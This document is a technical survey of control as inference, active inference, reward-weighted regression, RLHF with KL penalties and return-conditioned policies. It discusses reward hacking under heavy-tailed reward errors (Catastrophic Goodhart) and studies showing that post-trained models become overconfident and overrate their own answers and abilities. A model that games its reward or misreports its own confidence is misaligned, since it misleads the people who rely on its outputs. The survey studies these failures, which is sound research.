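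The information term can also make an agent choose badly. When the agent can see its state exactly, the term equals the entropy of the predicted next state, so pure randomness counts as information. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 1, while another gives no reward and sends the agent to one of eight places at random. At temperature 1, the second action gets a bonus of ln 8, about 2.1, so the agent prefers it, even though no one included randomness in its preferences. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this term can make an agent lose reward at a constant rate forever, even if it knows the dynamics and rewards perfectly.

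### Where each framework puts value

According to Millidge and colleagues, the two frameworks differ mainly in where they put value. Control as inference adds the optimality variable and leaves the rest of the model as an accurate description of the world, whereas active inference adds no variable and biases the model itself. They argue that the model therefore loses a *degree of freedom*, one thing it could otherwise represent independently.

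They show this with a variant they call *likelihood-AIF*. A model of a partly hidden world normally contains p(o | s), the probability of each observation in each state. This term describes how instruments behave, for example that a thermometer reads two degrees too high. The variant replaces this term with preferences, written p̃(o | s). If ln p̃(o | s) equals the log-probability of optimality, the variant's objective becomes exactly that of control as inference in a fully visible world. But the model can then no longer represent the thermometer's error, because the term that would have described it now encodes which readings are preferred.

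This result proves that active inference and control as inference coincide when the preferences are in the likelihood instead of the prior and the control problem has no hidden states. It does not prove that the two are the same in general, although people sometimes cite it as proof of that. In the usual form of active inference, the preferences are in the prior over observations, and the objective contains an information term that control as inference lacks.

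The contrast between a clean model and a biased one is also less sharp than it sounds. Control as inference starts with a clean model, but conditioning on success distorts it unless the designer freezes the dynamics. Active inference scores its plans with undistorted predictions, even though it starts with a biased prior. Decision quality depends more on the predictions used in scoring than on where the model stores value.

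### One prediction for two jobs

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns an older form of the theory, which has no expected free energy and only one kind of mental state, the prediction. When a prediction doesn't match the sensory evidence, the brain can revise the prediction or move the body until the prediction is true. The choice depends on *precision*, the weight given to the prediction relative to the evidence. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts with high precision that the hand is already at the cup, and reflexes then move the hand there.

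Yon, Heyes and Press object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) that precision is zero-sum, because more weight on the prediction means less on the evidence. If a cup is 30 centimetres away and the prediction that the hand is at the cup has nine times the weight of the senses, the brain estimates that the hand is 27 centimetres along before it has moved. If someone knocks the arm 5 centimetres off course, the estimate shifts by only half a centimetre. But experiments show that people notice such disturbances and correct for them in the middle of a reach, so one state cannot represent both where the hand is and where it should be.

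Yon and colleagues add two clinical cases. People with an addiction can crave a drug that they don't expect to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something they believe has no effect. Both cases are hard to describe without separating beliefs from desires. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish between the two, but they deny that this could be true of every level. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) still treats the problem as serious.

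Another objection is the *dark room problem*. An agent that wants only to avoid surprises should sit in a dark, silent room, where its predictions never fail. Defenders reply that animals stubbornly expect good conditions, such as a full stomach. On this view, an animal that stays in a dark room soon gets hungry, and its hunger is a prediction error that only food can remove.

This reply makes it difficult to explain how preferences change. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report the philosopher Colin Klein's point that a prediction can drive action only if evidence doesn't revise it. Otherwise a thirsty animal without water would learn to expect thirst and stop looking for a drink. But an animal that finds its water contaminated must revise the prediction that it will drink there. If it has only predictions, it needs a built-in exception for every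 such case, whereas an animal with separate desires can stop wanting that water.

Andy Clark's *Beyond desire?* (2020) answers that desires are real but consist of webs of prior "beliefs". Krupnik's *Born to act* (2025) also calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary, and defines desire as an inference from the agent's general emotional state to how strongly it commits to particular actions. Both replies redescribe desire as inference, but some states must still yield to evidence while others resist it.

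### Separate stores and separate rules

Junker and colleagues argue that newer models have already reintroduced desires. They call the older form *optimistic* predictive processing and the form with expected free energy *preference* predictive processing. In the standard software for the newer form, matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state, B the probability of each next state, and C the preferred outcomes. Experience updates A and B, while C usually stays fixed.

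Their example is an agent that prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. Suppose it starts with one imaginary sighting of each colour in A and a 90 per cent preference for red in C. After 98 blue sightings, it expects blue with 99 per cent probability and still prefers red. It would leave for a red place if it learned of one. The agent can believe one thing and want another, as the Humean theory of motivation requires.

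Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion from within the field. They distinguish models of movement, which need no desires, from models of decision-making, which contain terms that function as desires even though they are called beliefs in the mathematics. The red-and-blue agent supports this view, because matrix C guides its choices and doesn't follow the evidence. In these models, "belief" only means a probability distribution, so the word doesn't specify what the distribution is for.

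However, storing preferences in a separate matrix does not by itself keep them distinct from beliefs. Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed in 2021 that agents learn C by the same Bayesian counting that updates A and B. If the red-loving agent starts with nine counts for red and one for blue, the 98 blue sightings turn its preference into 92 per cent for blue, simply because it has seen blue most often. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to Italy who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that it must be their favourite, and eats it forever.

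They conclude that the theory faces a dilemma. If it has a single kind of state with a single update rule, it cannot explain how values change independently of beliefs. If it adds a separate rule for values, it can explain this, but it then resembles reinforcement learning and loses much of its claimed simplicity.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point about building AI systems. He worries about wishful thinking, in which a system comes to believe what it would like to be true. He thinks the human brain limits this by training its parts differently. Its world model learns from errors in predicting sensory input, and another part learns to estimate future reward, but neither learns to maximize reward. This is why people don't keep opening their wallets expecting to find a fortune. Byrnes objects that active inference makes wishful thinking worse by merging beliefs and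 desires, which he thinks a designer should keep separate.

His objection is strong against the optimistic form and against agents that learn preferences by counting, but much weaker against an agent with a fixed matrix C, which already follows his advice under another name. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends the broader theory behind active inference as a mathematical tool for describing physical systems in terms of beliefs. But such a description fits bacteria and birch trees as well as brains, so it doesn't determine which update rules a designer should use.

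### What information gain is worth

Kandemir and Çelikok ask whether the information term guides exploration well. They compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a leading method from reinforcement learning theory that adds a bonus to each action's estimated value to reflect how much too low that estimate may be. They give both agents the same beliefs about the dynamics. When both agents take the action they rate highest, they differ only in their exploration bonus.

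With a fixed reward, information gain is the worse guide to exploration because it shrinks too fast. After N tries of an action, the error in its estimated value is on the order of 1/√N, while the information still to be gained about the dynamics is on the order of 1/N. After 10,000 tries, these are 1/100 and 1/10,000. An agent that relies on information gain stops exploring while its estimates may still be wrong, and can permanently abandon the best action. Kandemir and Çelikok fix this by taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it to the range of possible values. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps, but their guarantee is still weaker than the one for Bayes-UCBVI.

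The repaired agent has an advantage when goals change in response to what it has learned. If an opponent looks at the agent's data and picks each new goal to exploit the errors in it, an agent using Bayes-UCBVI, whose bonus depends on the value of a particular goal, has losses that grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. Information gain depends only on what the agent knows about the dynamics, so the repaired bonus stays large enough for any goal. Keeping the estimate of ignorance independent of the agent's goals therefore has a practical benefit.

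But strict separation can also make an agent ignore useful information. In active inference, the agent conditions on its preferences and never treats them as evidence. If whoever sets the goals knows the environment, their choices reveal something about it. On the hardest problems that Kandemir and Çelikok construct, agents that ignore past goals lose about S^(1/4) times as much reward as the best agent that learns from them, where S is the number of states. With 10,000 states, they lose about ten times as much.

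Kandemir and Çelikok's derivations also show what keeps desires from distorting beliefs. Their versions of active inference and control as inference both fix the dynamics at the agent's learned estimate. If control as inference drops this constraint and infers the states and the dynamics as separate factors, the inferred dynamics are biased towards high-value states. They derive this from the equations but don't measure how much damage it does.

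## Reward-weighted likelihood and fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Control as inference and active inference both plan with a model of the world. Reward-weighted likelihood imitates past behaviour without planning, giving more weight to examples that earned more reward. Developers of language models use a closely related method when they fine-tune a text predictor with a reward. The model's probabilities begin as estimates of what people write, and fine-tuning mixes in what someone would like the model to write.

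### Sampling, weighting and refitting

In the basic method, *reward-weighted regression*, a system runs its current policy many times and records each state, the action it took there and the return that followed. It then fits a new policy by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Each record counts in proportion to its return, whereas ordinary imitation would count all records equally. The system then runs the new policy to collect new records and repeats the process.

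Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, work out what one round does when data are unlimited and the policy can take any form:

new policy(a | s) = old policy(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the plain average return after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average return from s under the old policy. An action whose average return is twice V(s) doubles in probability. The new probability of an action is the share of the old policy's return from s that came from taking it, so it combines how often the system took the action with how good the action is and measures neither alone.

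Štrupl and colleagues prove that a round never lowers any state's value, and that it raises a state's value whenever the policy still mixes better and worse actions there. Repeated rounds converge on an optimal policy. The proof requires positive rewards and assumes each new policy is computed exactly, so it doesn't cover neural networks, which can only approximate the new policy.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1997 that a reward-weighted training loop of this kind never lowers the expected return. They borrowed the loop from expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal applied it to robot control in 2007, for tasks with immediate rewards, and others soon extended it to longer sequences of actions. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (2018) uses similar principles, and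 advantage-weighted regression (2019) adapted the method to deep neural networks and stored data.

### Linear and exponential weights

A record cannot have a negative weight, so designers have to transform negative returns. They can add a constant, but then they need to know the lowest possible return. Many published versions exponentiate the returns instead, which always gives a positive weight, whatever the lowest return is.

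The choice matters a great deal in the two-action example, where action 1 gives +10 or −10 and action 2 gives +6 or +4. Adding 10 to each return gives average weights of 10 for action 1 and 15 for action 2. Exponentiating each return at temperature 1 strongly favours action 1 and gives the same weights as the exact posterior in control as inference. A third option is to estimate each action's average return and then exponentiate it, which matches the repaired version. The table shows the probability of action 2, the better action, if the policy starts by choosing at random.

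| | Linear weights | Exponentiated returns | Exponentiated averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 60% | 2% | 99.3% |
| After two rounds | 69% | 0.04% | over 99.99% |
| After ten rounds | 98% | practically 0% | over 99.99% |
| Average return after ten rounds | 4.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

Linear weights improve the policy slowly but reliably. A lucky run of action 1 gets a large weight, but the equally common unlucky runs get zero, so the average weight still reflects the action's average return. A larger constant slows learning further. Adding 100 instead of 10 would raise the probability of action 2 to only 51 per cent after one round. Exponentiated returns make the policy worse, because the lucky runs outweigh everything else. Dayan and Hinton's guarantee still holds, because it applies to whatever quantity is used as the weight. In the first round, the average exponentiated return rises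 from about 5,600 to 10,800, while the average return falls from 2.5 to 0.1.

Štrupl and colleagues show that a certain class of increasing transformations can change which policy is best, contrary to what Peters and Schaal argued in 2007, so they restrict their own method to linear weights. In its basic form, advantage-weighted regression exponentiates the sampled return minus the average value of the state, so it can reward luck. Subtracting the average value doesn't help, because it divides all the weights in a state by the same number. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation avoids the problem by exponentiating a learned estimate of each action's average value, provided the estimate is accurate. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, linear weighting keeps only the successes, and Russo's guarantee applies.

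Even linear weights are safe only if the system refits only its policy. Suppose the designers also use the weighted records to train a model of what follows each action. The +10 results of action 1 have a weight of 20 and the −10 results have a weight of 0, so the refitted model predicts that action 1 will always yield +10. The policy would improve, but the model's forecasts would become useless. It is hard to refit a language model's policy without also refitting its forecasts, because the same text contains both its choices and its statements about the world.

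### The best policy under a KL penalty

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a KL penalty for drifting away from its starting distribution. If π₀ is the starting model, π the trained model, r(x) the reward for text x and T the size of the penalty, the training maximises

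E[ r(x) ] − T × KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that nobody wants a model that can produce only one text. With the penalty, the best policy is

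π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp( r(x) / T ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = T log π*(x) − T log π₀(x) + T log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

T log Z − T × KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

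T is the temperature from control as inference, and the starting model replaces the equal action probabilities that Levine assumed. Levine notes that designers can move unequal starting probabilities into the reward without changing the result. Giving a text x the reward r(x) under the starting model π₀ is therefore equivalent to giving it the reward r(x) + T log π₀(x) with no starting model. The second description treats what the model learned about how people write as a preference for ordinary text, and we can't tell from the formula which description is right.

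Suppose users ask whether a certain type of patient will be home within a week. The starting model answers "yes" 30 per cent of the time, which matches the hospital's records. People prefer hopeful answers, so the reward for "yes" is one point higher than for "no". The best policy then answers "yes" 76 per cent of the time at T = 0.5, 54 per cent at T = 1 and 32 per cent at T = 10.

The 54 per cent is wrong as a forecast, since 30 per cent of these patients go home within a week. It doesn't reflect preference alone either, because a model that followed only the reward would always answer "yes". A starting model that answered "yes" 10 per cent of the time would also reach 54 per cent if the reward gap were 2.35 points.

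### What the Bayesian reading explains

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated distribution. Using the reward as evidence means assuming that the model is optimal by the reward's standard, which makes RLHF an instance of control as inference.

This reading explains the penalty, which otherwise looks like an arbitrary precaution. The penalty turns a search for the best text into an attempt to match a target distribution. The reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For example, if a chatbot must never swear, the target is the starting model's distribution with all texts containing swearing removed. Developers can train the model to match this target, or leave the model unchanged and discard any reply that contains swearing.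 If the result is bad, they may have chosen the wrong target or failed to reach it, and these problems need different remedies.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to those with the penalty. This is good evidence that staying near the starting distribution matters, but it doesn't show that rewards work as evidence about anything. In the hospital example, the update would be a real gain in knowledge if the extra point for "yes" came from a blood test result that is 2.7 times as common among patients who go home early. But the point came from people's liking for good news, and Bayes' rule gives the same update in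 both cases.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading doesn't explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as T. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance from the original model. At the same distance, the penalty produces a higher score from the reward model but no more of what people actually wanted. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real models may be some way from that point.

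The formula also assumes that the model writes the whole text, but an agent that searches the web or runs code receives parts of its transcript from outside. Applying the formula to the whole transcript would make favourable search results more probable. The same optimism arises in control as inference when conditioning on success is allowed to change the dynamics.

### Rewards with extreme errors

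The starting model is supposed to limit the harm from errors in the reward, because texts that people rarely write stay improbable unless their reward is very high. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that this protection depends on how large the errors can get. They split the reward into true usefulness plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model.

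For example, if an error larger than t has probability 1/t², an error above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises that probability to one in 100,000 gains at least ten points of average reward from these cases, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.00015. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, ten extra points would require a divergence of 50. In the Bayesian formula, a heavy tail makes Z infinite at every temperature, so the updated distribution doesn't exist. Selecting only texts with a reward above some high threshold fails for a similar reason, since nearly all of them exceed it because of their errors.

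If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily useful policies. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly on 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. If a policy used the best of these texts in 1 per cent of its replies, KL divergence would rise by 13.35 units and reward by only about 0.02 points, so the failure they had proved possible did not occur in these models. They warn that future reward models may have heavier tails, and that the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

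### Calibration after training

A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. The formula suggests that training on rewards could harm calibration even when the reward favours the right answers. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 70 per cent and answer B 30 per cent, and these are the correct odds. The reward model, which has no further information, scores A one point higher. At T = 0.2, the trained model gives A a probability of 99.7 per cent. This raises the share of correct answers from 58 to 70 per cent, but 99.7 per cent is far too high as a degree of confidence, because A is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

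OpenAI described such an effect in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which cites that report, models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and further training harms their calibration even when it makes them more accurate.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after *post-training*, which is everything developers do to a model once it has learned to predict text. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the researchers read the probability of each option directly from the network. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 6 percentage points to 22, while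 accuracy rose by about 5 points. The gap grew much less in the larger Llama model, from 6 to 11 points, than in the smaller Gemma model, from 6 to 42. The chat format explains little of the increase, since the average gap was still 19 points without it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the models each possible answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as text from the user. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers had supplied all the answers, so the apparent author was no evidence of whether an answer was right.

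Not all stages of post-training use rewards. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied the stages separately in OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every intermediate version. They asked each version to answer at random with stated probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and measured how much probability it put on the wrong answers.

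| OLMo-2 version | Share of probability on the wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 24% |
| After imitating example replies | 32% |
| After training on people's preferences | 41% |
| After training on rewards for checkable answers | 44% |

The preference stage did the most harm, but imitation alone did almost as much. Mistral 7B, whose developers describe imitation training but no RLHF, went from 20 to 45 per cent, so rewards are not the only cause. Training on more text is not the cause either, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code did slightly better than the original, at 17 per cent compared with 20.

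Jang and colleagues also found that a model can keep knowledge that its choices no longer reflect. GPT-4o answered A every time when it should have done so 70 per cent of the time, but it described the distribution correctly when asked. This is weak evidence because the prompt contained the numbers. A test with opinion surveys is more convincing. When GPT-4o played 100 different respondents, its answers misplaced 46 per cent of the probability relative to real survey results. When it estimated the distribution of answers directly, it misplaced 22 per cent. Post-training appears to turn the model's word probabilities from estimates into choices, but the model can still report some of the estimates when asked.

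Training on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, raises confidence too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it makes overconfident models more overconfident, even when their confidence on competition problems was already more than 30 points off. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that as this kind of training makes a model more accurate, its confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are right. Changing the objective to also account for the model's uncertainty improved both accuracy and calibration in two Qwen models, so greater accuracy doesn't have to come with worse calibration. The worse calibration results partly from what developers reward. Most tests give no points for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting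 ignorance.

Models also overestimate their own performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the other two families showed no trend. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) finds that agents judging a finished solution were less well calibrated than agents predicting success beforehand. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 per cent, much more than people with similar accuracy did.

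Training rewards models for success, so these results could reflect desire influencing belief. They could also reflect models' ignorance of their own limits, or a confident tone learned from human writing. None of the three comparisons tracks a single model through training, which would help separate these causes.

### Sampling the typical and the ideal

Another set of experiments tests more directly whether desirability influences a model's output. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) invented a hobby called "glubbing" so that no earlier opinion of it could affect GPT-4's answers. They gave the model 100 figures for how many hours people glub, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. One prompt praised glubbing as healthy and gave higher numbers better grades. Another described it as harmful and gave lower numbers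 better grades. The researchers then asked for the first number that came to mind and, separately, for the average.

The model's estimates of the average stayed close to 45 hours in both conditions, but the numbers that "came to mind" averaged 46.7 when more was better and 36.5 when less was better. They did not shift significantly when grades were absent or random. The model thus had an accurate estimate but gave a different number when asked for an example. The shift was less than two hours upwards and more than eight downwards. Part of it may come from the wording, because after a paragraph of doctors' advice, a request for a number of glubbing hours can sound like a request for a recommendation.

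The same paper's test with real topics is much weaker. GPT-4 gave an average, an ideal and a spontaneous number for 36 quantities, and in 24 cases the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average. But most of the spontaneous numbers were close to 3 whatever the question. The model gave 3.7 calories a day, against an average of 2,400, and 3.2 hours of sleep a night. The ideal amount of most things on the list, such as lies or parking tickets, is below the average, so a model that always answered 3 would often seem to lean towards the ideal.

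The later version of the work, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), describes sampling as a mixture of the statistically normal and the ideal. A summary by the same authors, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports a shift towards the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models. In one case study, GPT-4 played a doctor, and its estimates of patients' recovery times were shorter than average significantly more often than chance would explain.

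A distribution that favours whatever is both common and valued has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, but this doesn't show that RLHF produced it. People show the same tendency. In an earlier study, participants put average television viewing at 3.4 hours a day and the ideal at 1.6, and the number that came to mind averaged 2.9. A model that only imitated human writing could inherit this tendency without any reward. According to the summary, the tendency grows with model size and with RLHF or instruction training, which suggests that post-training strengthens it. However, the work separates the possible causes only coarsely, as the summary also acknowledges.

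### Do models overrate good outcomes?

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) set out to test whether models think good events are more likely than they are, which can't be inferred from overconfidence or a shift in spontaneous examples. Using 60 short scenarios on topics such as exams, business and health, they asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the matching bad outcome. They added the two percentages, subtracted 100, and called a model optimistic if the result was positive. By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, with scores from 4 to 17, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic.

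The score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so a model can score high by overrating both outcomes, without being optimistic in the usual sense. GPT-5.4-mini has one of the highest scores, at 13, but it gave good outcomes about 57 per cent on average and bad outcomes about 56. It tends to rate whatever the question mentions as likely and hardly favours good news. Cho and Koshiyama discuss the two probabilities separately and describe this result as joint inflation. A model that gave a start-up a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure would score −15 and count as pessimistic, even though it expected success. Claude Sonnet does seem mildly pessimistic, since it gave good outcomes about 43 per cent and bad outcomes about 49.

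The more informative part of the study compares 11 models before and after post-training. The score fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. This difference suggests that training on human preferences does not always make models more hopeful. But the same objection applies to these scores, and in the two larger Llama models about 40 per cent of the answers before post-training were unusable. When a scenario stated the true probability, every model repeated it correctly, so any bias arises only when a model has to form its own estimate.

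The scenarios are also fictional, so there are no true frequencies to compare the answers with. A direct test would follow one model through preference training and ask it at each stage about good and bad events whose frequencies are known and don't depend on its performance. None of these studies includes such a test. The formula shows how a preference for good news could lead to false forecasts, and the measurements show that post-training often distorts a model's probabilities, but nobody has yet shown that post-training systematically makes desirable events seem more likely to the model.

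## Return-conditioned policies: why asking for a high return can select for luck

Reward-weighted training weights each run by its return. Return-conditioned training weights all runs equally and gives the policy the return as an input. During training this input is the return the run achieved, and at run time the user sets it to the return they want. This is harmless when an action always has the same result, but when results depend partly on chance, the policy may copy behaviour that succeeded only through luck.

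### Turning reinforcement learning upside down

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate how much reward each action will bring and favour the actions with the highest estimates. In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the reverse, *upside-down reinforcement learning*, in which the model takes a desired return as input and predicts an action, without ever estimating how good the action is. Every run is an example of how to get the return it produced, so the model can learn from failures as well as successes.

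Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed sets of past data. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and wrote each run as a sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R_t is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from step t to the end of the run. A run with rewards of 3, 0 and 7 has returns-to-go of 10, 7 and 7. The network learns to predict each action from the current return-to-go and state, together with the steps just before them.

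At run time, the user supplies the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward from it before the next action. If the user requests 10 and the first action earns 3, the request drops to 7. If bad luck keeps the expected 3 points from arriving, the request stays at 10 and the agent has fewer steps in which to earn it. The model then imitates past runs that earned 10 from that position, and some of those runs needed luck to do it.

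Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a search for the shortest path through a network of nodes. The agent loses one point for each step until it reaches the goal, and the training data contain only random walks. When given the highest possible return as its target at each node, the model produces shortest paths without any training in planning. It can combine what it learned from different walks because the same step from a given node always leads to the same place.

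According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial requested return above the theoretical maximum, although a Decision Transformer performs worse when the request is too high or too low.

### The policy that results

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. Let b(a | s) be the behaviour policy, which produced the data. The model learns how often each action occurred among the runs that passed through state s and went on to earn R. By Bayes' rule, this is

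π(a | s, R) = b(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

The numerator P(R | s, a) is the probability of earning exactly R after taking action a, and the denominator is the same probability averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. If an action makes the requested return twice as likely as this average, conditioning doubles the action's probability. Reward-weighted regression also multiplies the behaviour policy's probabilities by a ratio, but it uses the ratio of average returns, Q/V, whereas the return-conditioned formula does not use an action's average return.

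In the two-action example, action 1 gives +10 or −10 and action 2 gives +6 or +4. A return of 10 follows action 1 half the time and never follows action 2, so it makes up a quarter of the randomly collected data. A request for 10 gives action 1 a probability of

1/2 × (1/2) / (1/4) = 1.

If asked for a return of +10 or −10, the agent takes action 1 every time, because only action 1 can produce those returns. It earns 0 on average. If asked for 6 or 4, it takes action 2 every time and earns 5 on average. Here the requested return only selects an action that could produce it, so asking for a higher return can lead to a lower average return.

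Villaflor and colleagues show that a related system, the Trajectory Transformer, makes the same choice by a different method. It predicts future states and rewards as well as actions, then searches its predictions for the continuation with the highest return. Even when its forecasts are perfectly accurate, with a fair coin for each action, the search treats the coin's outcome as something it can choose. It finds the branch in which action 1 yields 10, and so takes action 1. The standard Decision Transformer predicts only actions, so it makes no false forecast about the coin, but it still acts like an agent that is certain the coin will land in its favor.

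### How much chance the method tolerates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the request. Their theorem covers runs of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and makes these assumptions:

- *Coverage*: from every starting state, at least a share c of the behaviour policy's runs earn the requested return.
- *Near-determinism*: after any action, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most e.
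- *Consistency*: the request falls by exactly the reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

The average return is then below the average request by at most

e × (1/c + 2) × H².

Suppose a run has 10 steps and one past run in ten earned the requested return. If the environment departs from its usual response once in a thousand steps, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. At once in a hundred steps, the limit rises to 12 points, which is more than the 10 available, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

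The ratio e/c explains much of this sensitivity. If flukes are about as common as the returns the user asks for, most of the runs that earned such a return may be flukes. Asking for a high return makes c small, which increases this risk. It also leaves the model with few examples to learn from, which is a separate problem.

If nothing is random after the start, e is zero and the agent earns exactly the return the user requests. Requesting the best achievable return then produces an optimal policy, provided the data contain runs that achieve it. The starting state can still be random, because the agent sees it before acting.

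Some failures can be fixed by asking for a different return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider a safe action that always returns slightly less than 1, say 0.99, and a gamble that returns 1 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. If asked for a return of 1, the policy always takes the gamble, but lowering the request to 0.99 makes it always take the safe action.

Another of their examples has no good request at all. Suppose action A pays 1 with probability 0.99, action B pays 1 with probability 0.01, and the behaviour policy takes A only 1 per cent of the time. In 10,000 runs, the data will then typically contain:

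| | Runs | Runs that paid 1 | Runs that paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Action B | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

Half of the runs that returned 1 used action A. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore picks A half the time and gets an average return of 0.5, when it could get 0.99 by always picking A. If asked for 0, it almost always picks B, and the data contain no other returns to request. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Comparing the two rows of the table shows that A is better. The return-conditioned model instead compares the actions within a single column, and B is as common as A among the runs that returned 1 because B was tried much more often, even though it rarely succeeds.

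### Tasks where it works

The Decision Transformer did well in its original tests. On simulated walking and running tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that estimates the value of actions, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of all the data averaged 46.4. The Decision Transformer also scored higher than CQL on two of four Atari games, but slightly lower on one and far lower on Qbert.

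Part of the Decision Transformer's success came from focusing on the better runs. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the fraction of the data with the highest returns, which often worked as well when data were plentiful. On one walking task, imitating the best quarter scored 80.9, against 74.0 for the Decision Transformer. The comparison slightly favors imitation, because choosing the right fraction required trials in the environment.

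Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that these benchmarks hide the problem because they are deterministic or nearly so. This also supports the method's defenders, since many useful tasks are close to deterministic, and a method that needs only supervised learning has real advantages there. Writing text is the clearest example. Driving in traffic and holding a conversation are different because other people's choices affect the result.

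### Tests with luck in them

Paster and colleagues built three tasks in which luck matters. In the first, a gambling game, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The behaviour policy chose among the three actions at random, so a third of the runs that earned 1 came from this gamble. The formula predicts that a model asked for 1 will average

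(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17.

The Decision Transformer's best measured result was −0.02, which is close to this prediction given the variation between training runs.

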